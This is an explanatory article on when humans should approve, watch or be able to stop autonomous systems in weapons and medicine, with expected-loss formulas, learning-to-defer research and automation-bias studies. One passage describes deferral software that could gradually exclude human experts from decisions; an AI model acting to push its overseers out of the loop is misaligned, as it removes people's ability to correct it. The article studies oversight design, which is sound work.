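# Human Oversight Thresholds for Autonomous Systems That Make Life-and-Death Decisions

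## Decisions about life and the ways humans supervise them

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that people approve, watch or stop the actions of a machine that works without continuous control. It matters most where a mistake can kill, as with weapons, self-driving cars, medical devices and diagnostic software. For each system, someone must decide whether a person must approve every action in advance, a person need only watch and be able to step in, or the machine may act alone. An oversight threshold is the set of conditions under which a decision must move to a stricter arrangement.

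Life-and-death decisions differ considerably in speed and kind. Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun with its own radar, is a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, it autonomously searches for targets, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists a working range of 5 kilometres down to 300 metres. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, crosses that zone in about sixteen seconds, or about seven at twice the speed of sound. According to Kunstmann's *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025), guns of this type exist to respond faster than humans can.

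A driverless car that brakes for a pedestrian has even less time. At 50 kilometres per hour, it would travel about 21 metres in the second and a half that a remote supervisor might need to respond, so it brakes without human approval. The car also has no target. If it kills someone, it does so by accident, either because it failed to stop or because it braked unnecessarily and caused a crash behind it.

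Software that ranks people or buildings for attack works more slowly and does not fire weapons itself. One example is Israel's Habsora system, also known as the Gospel, which proposes targets. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) summarises press reports that the system compares telephone, image and location data before it produces an alert, checking for instance whether a flagged telephone number is at a particular address. An analyst then looks at the result, and an officer decides whether to order a strike.

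### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms usually describe these arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's approval before each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it acts and no one can approve or stop the individual action.

In engineering, a "loop" is a process in which a controller measures the result of its last action and corrects itself. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the term in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. In 2012 Human Rights Watch used a three-way version of this division to classify weapons: robots that use force only on a human command, robots that an operator oversees and can override, and robots that need no human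 input.

The same weapon can operate with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop. In manual mode, the Phalanx computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but an operator must fire the gun, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, the computer identifies the threat, fires and assesses the result, while an operator who can override it is on the loop. If that operator leaves the panel, or a missile arrives too fast for anyone to react, no one can stop the engagement. The human is then out of the loop, even though the gun, software and mode have not changed.

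Stricter human control does not guarantee a better outcome. During a joint gunnery exercise, the Phalanx gun on the Japanese ship Yugiri shot down a US Navy A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived. According to National Security Journal, the review board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's range. One accident cannot show which mode is safer.

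A newer example is Bullfrog, a counter-drone system that the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, international law lecturer Elliot Winter counts it among fielded autonomous weapons and says it detects and tracks aerial threats and automatically aims firearms at them. It is unclear from this description whether an operator must order each burst. If so, Bullfrog keeps a human in the loop; if not, it works much as Phalanx does in automatic mode.

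DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Department of Defense should stop using terms like "in the loop", partly because the label depends on where one draws the loop. His civilian example is adaptive cruise control, which can slow or brake the car without the driver's input. A driver who sets the cruise control and steers is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance. People disagree in the same way about uncrewed aircraft that take general orders from a pilot flying nearby. Some would say the pilot is on the loop, but Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of it.

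Much of this ambiguity disappears once one specifies the unit of decision, such as a single attack or braking manoeuvre, and asks what a person can do about it. DiNapoli's other complaint, that the labels don't measure the quality of oversight, is harder to answer. An officer who approves every proposal without reading it counts as a human in the loop.

### Automation, intervention and the reach of a decision

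"More autonomy" may mean that the machine does more of the work, that a person has less chance to intervene, or that a person's last decision comes earlier and is broader in scope. Each of these can change without the others.

Switching Phalanx from manual to automatic mainly changes a person's chance to intervene, since the computer already finds, evaluates and tracks the missile in manual mode. Winter cites a survey of the debate by Amanda Musco Eklund of Umeå University, in which proposals for human control range from an ability to cancel, suspend or modify attacks, through intervention "at any point in time", to direct control throughout.

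When a bomb steers itself to coordinates fixed in advance, a person has chosen the exact target, even though nobody may be able to call the bomb back after release. CNAS (2021) describes a US Army missile, designed to carry six anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles, that leaves some of the target selection to the submunitions. The operator selects a group of vehicles, and each submunition then searches for and attacks one of them. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that loiters in the air, leaves more of the selection to the weapon. The operator sets the area, and the Harpy searches it for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation.

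A commander who activates an autonomous weapon over an area for an hour chooses the kind of target, the boundaries and the period, and judges the risk to anyone else in the area acceptable, but does not decide on each attack. If a bus stops beside a targeted radar fifty minutes in, the commander will not have considered it when activating the weapon.

Three rules of the law of war apply to that commander. The rule of distinction allows attacks only against fighters and military objects. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible steps to verify targets and reduce civilian harm. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage.

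Lawyers disagree about whether the commander can satisfy these rules when activating the weapon. On Sari's account, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must complete target verification before launch. Sari thinks this is impossible when the weapon finds its own targets. Verification, he argues, involves gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the target in law and establishing which particular person or object is about to be attacked, and this last step is impossible until the weapon has found something. Proportionality raises the same problem, because the weighing of civilian harm applies only to attacks on military targets and so has to follow verification. The ICRC's position would in effect let commanders use such weapons only where they already know that whatever fits the profile will be a lawful target. On Sari's view, part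 of the duty remains to be done after launch, by a person who is still watching or by the machine.

Some limits under discussion at the United Nations each fall on a single scale. Confining a weapon to a defined perimeter shortens the reach of the decision to activate it, and a way to switch it off in time keeps human intervention possible, but neither reduces the work the machine does.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

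An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator. *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, traces the most common form of this definition to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the US definitions depend on the operator's role, not on the sophistication of the technology. A gun that entered service in 1980 can therefore qualify even if it contains no modern AI. A weapon that its operator can override can also qualify, so an autonomous weapon system may have a human either on the loop or out of it.

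Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this broad definition the "standard" view and object that it covers missile interceptors, some guided missiles, landmines and perhaps even a chatbot that picks out people online and sends them propaganda. They contrast it with "demanding" definitions, such as the one Britain's Ministry of Defence once used, which reserved the word autonomous for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Under that definition, the Ministry could state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. It has since adopted a less strict definition. In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed another demanding definition, which requires an artificial agent that can change its own internal states, and possibly its own rules, in pursuit of a goal.

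Lundgren and Wood object that no state could properly test, or lawfully deploy, a weapon that rewrites its own rules in use, so a definition that requires this ability would settle the legal argument in advance. The objection is strong against requiring rule-changing, but Taddeo and Blanchard make that ability optional. Their definition does require a weapon to change its internal states, but almost any computer does that. Lundgren and Wood's own base definition stays close to the standard one. They add "machine-based" to exclude dogs and soldiers, and "if properly functioning" so that a weapon that malfunctions is still regulated. The wide definition has an advantage for questions of oversight, because the problem of who can stop a weapon arises whether or not it learns.

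On 4 September 2026, governments agreed on a working description of lethal autonomous weapons in a group of experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms treaty. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the description covers weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target with resulting loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The agreement included 128 countries, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The description is not binding, and in November US and Russian opposition left the treaty's members without a mandate to negotiate further law, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

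The group's chair said, according to a United Nations transcript of the session, that the test in the draft description is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Lundgren and Wood think this is too broad, because even a system built only to hit equipment can cause deaths, for example when debris from a target falls on an inhabited area. The ICRC (2026) disagrees, and its working paper on the draft calls the description "workable and principled" and warns states not to narrow it. Delegations also argued over whether to list "identify" beside "select" and "engage", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. Requiring a weapon to perform more functions autonomously would mean that the description covers fewer weapons.

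The chair also distinguished systems by how specifically humans choose the targets. A system falls outside the description if the people responsible for an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but falls inside it if they have named only a category and the system determines which members to attack. On that reading, the submunitions released over a chosen group of vehicles would seem to be excluded and the Harpy included.

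### Software that recommends and people who order

A decision-support system recommends or ranks actions, and a person then decides which to order. By definition, at least one human decision comes between its output and any use of force. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, noted that an earlier draft of the UN text would therefore not cover such systems. It added that some participants in the debate see the same legal and humanitarian concerns in them as in the systems the draft would cover.

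It makes sense to treat the two together because an officer choosing from a ranked list sees what the software has put on it, and a mistaken entry near the top may cost lives just as a mistaken shot does. Sari observes that some of these tools inform decisions the operator still has to make, while others may reduce the operator's role to confirming a choice. The tools are also used on a large scale. Project Maven, the American programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite images, has grown into a system that the Department of Defense is adopting widely. An executive at Palantir, which built the system, called it "instrumental" to the US war effort in Iran.

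The technical difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon is also small. Removing one approval step, so that the same analysis goes straight to a weapon instead of to an analyst's screen, turns decision support into part of an autonomous weapon, much as a change of mode does on Phalanx. The agreed UN wording makes this a practical concern. Earlier drafts used the term "functionally integrated" components, but the final text requires only that components operate together. EJIL: Talk! suggests that, read literally, the final text could cover individual sensors and analytical programs in a military network merely because they can feed an autonomous attack.

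There is usually more than one decision to supervise. In NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff first locate and describe a possible target and add it to a list of candidates. They check the intelligence and decide whether the target is lawful, then rank the approved targets against each other and assess proportionality. Before firing, the crew must confirm that what they see is the target on the list. For targets that appear suddenly, staff compress these steps into a much shorter process. Sari finds that automated tools are used at every stage, though no single tool runs the whole sequence. The officer who gives the final order may therefore be relying on several earlier machine outputs, and nobody can tell from that officer's approval whether anyone examined them.

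## What an oversight threshold is and how one can be calculated

An oversight threshold can be a category or a number. A hospital uses a category if it requires a radiologist to sign off every cancer diagnosis. It uses a number if it lets software clear any scan with a risk score below 0.05 and sends the rest to a radiologist. Either way, someone has judged which side of the threshold justifies a person's attention. Simple arithmetic can settle part of that judgement if the error rates of the system and the reviewer are known.

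### What a threshold can depend on

The first factor in setting a threshold is how severe a mistake could be, and whether anyone can undo it matters nearly as much. A car that brakes for a plastic bag can drive on unless another car has hit it from behind, but nobody can reverse a death. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives costly or irreversible consequences as the reason for supervising software agents while they run. A threshold can also depend on how often the system errs on decisions of a given kind and, separately, on how uncertain the present case is. For example, software that misreads one scan in a hundred overall may misread one in three from a faulty scanner.

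The threshold also depends on whether the overseer has time to respond before the action takes effect, and on how many decisions they must review. Someone reviewing sixty decisions an hour cannot give each as much care as someone reviewing six. It also depends on how closely conditions match those in which engineers tested the system. A low error rate over open desert in clear weather is weak evidence of how the system will perform over a town in fog.

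*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, combines factors of this kind in a matrix that rates each pairing of severity and likelihood of harm from negligible to extreme. The inputs include the weapon's payload and range, the people within its reach, and safeguards such as remote deactivation. Weak evidence raises the rating. For example, a targeting error with an estimated chance below 20 per cent, based on poor data, may be treated the same as another failure with a chance of 20 to 40 per cent, based on good data.

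That is a sensible way to treat poor testing, but the bands are too coarse for deciding when a person must approve an attack. In the illustrative matrix, even the gravest harm has a "low" rating if its likelihood is under 20 per cent. A weapon that attacked the wrong target once in a thousand engagements would fall in the same cell as one that did so once in six. Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix as a starting point and decline to put numbers on the legal principles, partly because such numbers can look arbitrary. An approval rule has to separate small probabilities from very small ones, which requires a calculation.

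### Expected loss with and without review

Imagine hospital software that proposes doses of a powerful drug, which a pump then delivers. A nurse could check each proposal first. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

- p, the chance that a proposed dose is wrong
- d, the share of wrong doses that the nurse stops
- f, the share of right doses that the nurse stops by mistake
- W, the cost of giving a wrong dose
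- M, the cost of missing a right one
- T, the cost of the delay

Without review, the average loss per proposal is pW. With review, the nurse lets through a share 1 − d of the wrong doses, at a cost of p(1 − d)W, and stops some right ones, at a cost of (1 − p)fM. Every proposal also incurs the delay. Review therefore pays when

p(1 − d)W + (1 − p)fM + T < pW,

which rearranges to

p > (fM + T) / (dW + fM).

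The numerator is the loss from reviewing a correct proposal. The denominator grows mainly with dW, the harm the nurse prevents when a proposal is wrong.

An example with invented numbers shows how the threshold depends on the share of wrong doses the nurse catches. Suppose giving a wrong dose causes a loss of 100 units, withholding a right dose a loss of 10, and the delay from review a loss of 0.5, and that the nurse wrongly stops 5 per cent of right doses. If the nurse catches 60 per cent of wrong doses, review reduces the average loss once p exceeds about 1.7 per cent. If the nurse catches only 10 per cent, p must exceed about 9.5 per cent. The table gives the average loss per proposal at several error rates, including the loss from blocking every proposal without review.

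| Chance the proposal is wrong | Act without review | Review, d = 0.6 | Review, d = 0.1 | Block without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 15% | 15.0 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 8.5 |
| 25% | 25.0 | 10.9 | 23.4 | 7.5 |

With the better nurse, review is the best choice only between two thresholds, 1.7 per cent and about 18 per cent. Below that range the pump should act alone, and above it the hospital should block the dose without review.

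Doctors have used this mathematics for decades to decide when to order a test. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, derive a "test threshold", the probability of disease below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and an upper threshold, above which treatment should start without a test. The pump formula is the same calculation, with the nurse as a diagnostic test for wrong doses and blocking as the treatment. Charles Peirce calculated the average profit from tornado forecasts in the same way in 1884, and Pauker and Kassirer worked out both medical thresholds in 1980. Clinicians often weigh the same things without the arithmetic. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis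 before giving chemotherapy.

### What follows from a weak reviewer

A worse reviewer justifies less review, because a nurse who is worse at spotting wrong doses stops fewer of them, while the check takes just as long and stops just as many right doses. In the example, a nurse who catches under about 10.5 per cent of wrong doses is never worth consulting, because at every error rate either acting or blocking without review leads to a smaller expected loss.

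This result justifies removing the nurse only if d is fixed and the pump is going to run anyway. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are wrong and the nurse catches a tenth of them (d = 0.1). Letting the pump act alone then has the lowest loss in the table, at 5 units per dose. Better training or a clearer display that raised d to 0.6 would cut the loss to 3 units, so the hospital could spend up to 2 more units per dose on the improvement without being worse off. Reviewers often do badly because their employer gave them too little time or information, and the employer should not be allowed to use their poor performance as a reason to remove them.

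The table compares only ways of using the software, but the hospital could also leave the pump unused and have nurses and doctors work out doses themselves. If they lose 4 units per dose on average, an unreviewed pump that loses 5 should not be used, even if adding a reviewer would not reduce the loss.

### Time, workload and repeated faults

So far the pump has waited for the nurse, who is therefore a human in the loop, and every veto counts. With a human on the loop, the drug starts to flow while the nurse watches, and a veto counts only if it arrives before the drug takes effect. Let q be the share of vetoes that arrive in time. Both d and f are multiplied by q, because a late veto neither prevents a wrong dose nor interferes with a right one. If only a quarter of vetoes arrive in time, a nurse who recognises 60 per cent of wrong doses prevents 15 per cent of them, and the threshold rises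 from 1.7 to about 4.1 per cent. If none arrive in time, supervision has no benefit at any error rate.

Making the machine wait solves that problem but increases T. In the example, once the loss from the delay exceeds 5 units, review is never the best choice, even with the better nurse. The Phalanx gun is an extreme case because the ship could be lost if approval is slow.

Workload also limits oversight. Reviewing sixty proposals an hour at three minutes each takes 180 minutes, enough to occupy three reviewers without a break, and even three would fall behind when proposals arrived in a burst. A single reviewer could spend one minute on each, presumably with less success, or examine twenty and let the other forty through. In the second case, a reviewer who stops 60 per cent of the wrong doses they see would stop only 20 per cent of the total. If the forty had to wait instead, the backlog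 would grow by two hours of work every hour.

A reviewer who can examine only twenty cases should pick the ones where review is expected to prevent the most harm. When review time is scarce, the threshold therefore rises until the number of cases above it matches the number that staff can handle. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a formal method by Alves and colleagues for allocating cases this way, which accounts for the experts' capacity and for some errors being worse than others.

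Handing over a case can also make the next one harder. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts whose accuracy rises as they warm up and then declines with each further case. In one curve, accuracy rises from 90 per cent to nearly 100 and then falls towards 70. The software counts the cases it has handed over and hands over those where it expects the expert to help most. At every split of the work tested, sharing cases did better than leaving them all to the expert or all to the machine. Because the experts were simulated, the result shows only that the method works if people tire as the curves predict. For the pump, it suggests that T should include the errors a tired nurse will make later in the shift.

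A repeating fault can cause harm many times before anyone notices it. If someone enters the wrong drug concentration and the system delivers thirty doses an hour, it will have given five wrong doses by the time a supervisor who needs ten minutes to spot the problem does so. Four wards running the same settings would have given twenty. The number of errors is the rate of action multiplied by the time to detection, so a hospital that could tolerate at most two wrong doses from a fault on one ward would have to limit the system to twelve doses an hour or find the fault within four minutes. A person who approves each dose might catch the first wrong one and prevent the rest, a benefit of review that the single-decision formula leaves out.

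Errors can also compound when later actions build on earlier ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this for software agents. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β the strength with which errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review every action when h exceeds c and none otherwise. If they do spread and h is below c, the best value of a is (c − h) / (2βh), provided that this is less than one. In the book's illustration, h is a third of c and a comes to 0.78, so people should review about a fifth of the actions. The book presents this as a conceptual model and offers no data to support it. The model does explain how review can be worthwhile even when each action on its own would fall below the threshold.

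### Handing over only the doubtful cases

The pump example uses one value of p for all proposals, though some doses are routine and others unusual. If software can estimate p for each case, it can handle the routine ones and pass the rest to a person. In 1957, C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for machines that read printed characters, which is to decline to answer when the chance of error exceeds the penalty for declining. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for declining. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 0.8, "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. The pump formula gives the same threshold if the reviewer never errs and each review carries a penalty of 0.2.

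Some recent work still assumes a human reviewer who makes no errors. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of overseeing software agents by assigning a higher cost to each decision sent to a person than to one left to the agent, and adding a penalty for each error in the decisions left to the agent. It includes no penalty for the person's errors, so the calculation will tend to favour escalation too much.

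Research on "learning to defer" drops the assumption. The software learns to estimate both its own chance of being right and the expert's, and hands over a case when the expert's chance is at least as high. If it estimates its own chance at 90 per cent, it should keep a case that the expert would get right 85 per cent of the time and hand over one where that figure is 95 per cent. In its basic form the method counts every error equally and ignores the expert's time, so using it for a drug pump would mean putting W, M and T back in.

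An expert's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared about 83 per cent of healthy mammograms in the early morning and 72 per cent later in the morning. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick built a system that tracks such changes and tested it mostly on simulated experts. On chest X-rays, with a simulated radiologist who tired over the week, the system raised a standard measure of how well scores separate sick and healthy patients from 0.792 to 0.837. With the recorded answers of three real people labelling everyday images, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

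When the software rates the expert as unreliable, it takes over more cases. It receives the expert's results only on the cases it hands over, so it may not detect when the expert recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest that the software occasionally defer just to gather feedback, and that experts remain able to override it. Without those precautions, a mistaken estimate of d could gradually exclude the human from decisions.

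*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) adds a third option besides deciding or handing the case to a person: asking for more information about the patient. Asking makes sense when the missing fact is easy to get and a clinician would have to ask for it anyway. A weapon could similarly make a second sensor pass if there is time.

How much review a system needs depends heavily on whether its uncertain cases are the ones it gets wrong, which an average error rate does not show. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent.

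### Setting the cut-off from evidence

An organisation that does not know p can have experts check a sample. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, developed a procedure for software in which one component writes an answer and another scores it. They run the software on pilot tasks at randomly chosen cut-off scores, and an expert marks the first answer that meets the cut-off. For each possible cut-off, they calculate the probability of seeing as few errors as the expert found if the true error rate were the highest the organisation tolerates. They keep the cut-offs for which this probability is low enough, after correcting for testing many at once, and choose the one that releases the most answers without review.

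On questions about financial reports, with an error limit of 5 per cent, the share of answers released automatically rose from 2.5 to 24.2 per cent as expert checks accumulated, and about 1.2 per cent of released answers were wrong. Simpler rules based on consistently high scores either exceeded the limit or released almost nothing. Cho and Sun also prove that a stricter cut-off does not always lower the error rate among released answers.

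Their test is also harder to meet where mistakes kill, because demonstrating a lower error rate takes more checked answers. To conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a single rule errs less than 5 per cent of the time, an expert would have to check 59 released answers and find no errors. The number rises to about 180 for the 1.7 per cent threshold in the pump example, and to about 30,000 for an error rate of one in ten thousand. Few weapons will ever have a record of that many realistic, independently checked engagements, and the guarantee no longer holds if the software changes or the new cases differ from the sample.

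### Where the premises fail

The value of p is hard to know in new conditions, which is when it matters most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images under disturbances such as cloud and motion blur. On clean images, setting aside the 10 per cent of cases with the lowest confidence improved accuracy on the rest. This improvement shrank to zero as the disturbances grew, and for the most overconfident models, setting those cases aside lowered accuracy. The models were making mistakes with high confidence, so handing only the low-confidence cases to a person would not catch those mistakes.

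Medical software has similar trouble even when operating conditions don't change. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites audits of models reading brain scans in which average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. In intensive-care data, *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found that deferring uncertain predictions could make results substantially worse, because models were often unsure when right and sure when wrong, especially about rarer conditions. The usual summary measures of performance still looked good. Testing confidence separately for each condition is a partial safeguard, as is sending any case outside the tested range to a person, whatever confidence the model reports. Sending such cases to a person only helps if someone can recognise them, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that for flexible software agents nobody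 can list every sequence of actions or every failure in advance.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer is as accurate on the cases the machine gets wrong as on any others. Mammography data show that this can be far from true. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) applied an AI risk score to 114,229 past mammograms that radiologists had already read without it. At a cut-off of 0.20, the AI would have cleared 85,220 of them, including 223 from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The radiologists had missed 82 of those 223 cancers (37 per cent), but only 66 of the 641 cancers in the group that the AI would have kept for review (10 per cent). Their overall detection rate of 83 per cent would give a d of 0.83, but the value that matters for reviewing the AI's clearances is 0.63. Automation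 bias cannot explain the gap, since the radiologists never saw the AI's scores, but some cancers are hard for both the AI and radiologists to see.

Norwegian data support the same conclusion more strongly. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70 per cent of examinations that the AI scored lowest. These included 107 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and 625 that were found only later. On those figures, the radiologists caught about 15 per cent of the cancers in the low-scoring group and 83 per cent of those in the rest. The 15 per cent understates their performance, because some of the later cancers will have developed after the screening. Even so, a second look adds less than expected when the same cases are difficult for both the AI and the reviewer. A reviewer with different information,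 such as a physical examination or another sensor, should do better than one who looks at the same image again.

The choice of threshold can alter d by changing the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral software tends to defer a disproportionate share of rare cases. On chest X-rays where only about 3 per cent of the training images showed the condition of interest, software set to defer a tenth of all cases deferred 38 to 48 per cent of those with the condition. The researchers then asked 226 lay people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth, without feedback. People who saw equal numbers of each got 72 per cent of the smooth ones right. When nine in ten were smooth, that fell to 62 per cent, possibly because participants distrusted long runs of the same answer and switched. Doctors may react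 differently, but an engineer who measures d on a balanced sample may get the wrong value if the software sends reviewers a lopsided one.

Telling a person that the software has abstained can also affect that person's decision. In an experiment with simulated cases of acute respiratory failure, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) found that withholding doubtful predictions protected clinicians from bad advice overall but left more patients who needed treatment without it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) concludes from this and related work that deferral changes where errors occur instead of eliminating them.

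### Putting a price on W

In life-and-death decisions, W has to include deaths, and health economists include them openly. Böttcher and Felder calculate the benefit of treatment as the years of healthy life gained, multiplied by what a decision-maker will pay for each year, minus the cost of treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which applies test thresholds to patients in rural Burkina Faso, similarly multiplies the death rates from the disease and from its treatment by a cost.

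W, M and T do not always need to be measured in money, because only the ratios between them affect the threshold. If a wrong dose and a withheld dose can both kill, W and M can be counted in expected deaths. The values need a price when T includes staff time or equipment, or when M is a different kind of loss from W, such as a missed military advantage.

If W rises tenfold in the pump example, to 1,000, the threshold for review falls from 1.7 to 0.17 per cent, and the threshold for blocking falls from 18 to about 2.2 per cent. Some people would refuse to set any finite value on a life, which in this model means letting W grow without limit. Both thresholds then go to zero, and the hospital should never give the drug, with or without a nurse. Anyone who thinks a patient should sometimes get a risky drug has accepted some finite trade-off, though there may still be moral reasons not to leave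 it to a machine.

Running the calculation backwards gives the value of W that an existing cut-off implies. In the group that Bernstein and colleagues' AI would have cleared at 0.20, radiologists read 85,220 mammograms, found 141 cancers and recalled 5,803 healthy women for further tests, or about 600 readings and 41 false recalls for each cancer found. At the stricter cut-off of 0.05, the AI would have cleared 41,127 mammograms, in which radiologists had found 30 cancers, at almost 1,400 readings and 81 false recalls each. The choice between the two cut-offs depends on the women whose scores fall between them, among whom finding one cancer took about 400 readings and 30 false recalls. A clinic that picks 0.20 has decided that finding a cancer is not worth that many readings and recalls, unless it expects radiologists with fewer images to read to find enough extra cancers among the remaining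 women to make up for those missed.

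## When human approval is a real check

The review formula depends on the share of the machine's wrong proposals that a reviewer stops and the share of its right ones that the reviewer stops by mistake. Approval is a real check only if the first share is clearly larger than the second. A nurse who refuses one dose in twenty at random stops 5 per cent of the wrong doses and 5 per cent of the right ones, which is no better than having the pump skip every twentieth dose.

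### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. In practice, someone approving a strike or a dose needs time, competence, information that does not come from the machine, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

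Without independent information, the other four conditions achieve little. If software labels a building as a barracks because of an old database entry, and the reviewer checks the label against the same database, the check will confirm the label however careful the reviewer is. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed the value of a second source. Child-welfare staff there use a computed risk score to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate, and for a period the fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had the caller's allegation and could look up the family's records.

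People have less time for each decision as their workload grows. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had participants redirect simulated cruise missiles in flight towards newly reported targets. Participants performed about as well with twelve missiles as with eight, but worse with sixteen.

Working with a machine can make reviewers less competent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. A reviewer who loses the skill to do the task unaided also loses the skill to spot the machine's mistakes.

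Formal authority to refuse is a weak check if people suffer for using it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that a real attack would not have started with five missiles and that ground radar had not confirmed them. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep up his log. In targeting, the incentives usually favour approval, because officers share the blame for approving a bad target with analysts, lawyers and the software but answer alone for the missed chance if they refuse a good one.

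Small weaknesses in several conditions add up to a poor check. Suppose that, when a proposal is wrong, the reviewer has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of four conditions: having the information that would expose the error, having time to look at it, understanding what it means, and being willing and able to refuse. If these chances are independent, the reviewer stops only 41 per cent of wrong proposals. If one condition were always met, that would rise to 51 per cent.

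### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested 80 students in a simple flight simulation. All had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that watched the gauges and was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found the same kinds of mistake among 25 airline pilots in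 a simulator. When a false message reported an engine fire, pilots shut the engine down although the other instruments looked normal, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

Experience helps people catch an automated system's errors, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82 per cent correctly when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong.

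The problem persists with newer systems that explain their advice in fluent prose. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. Half the doctors saw correct advice from a language model in every case, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors were free to ignore the advice, but average diagnostic scores were 85 per cent in the first group and 73 per cent in the second.

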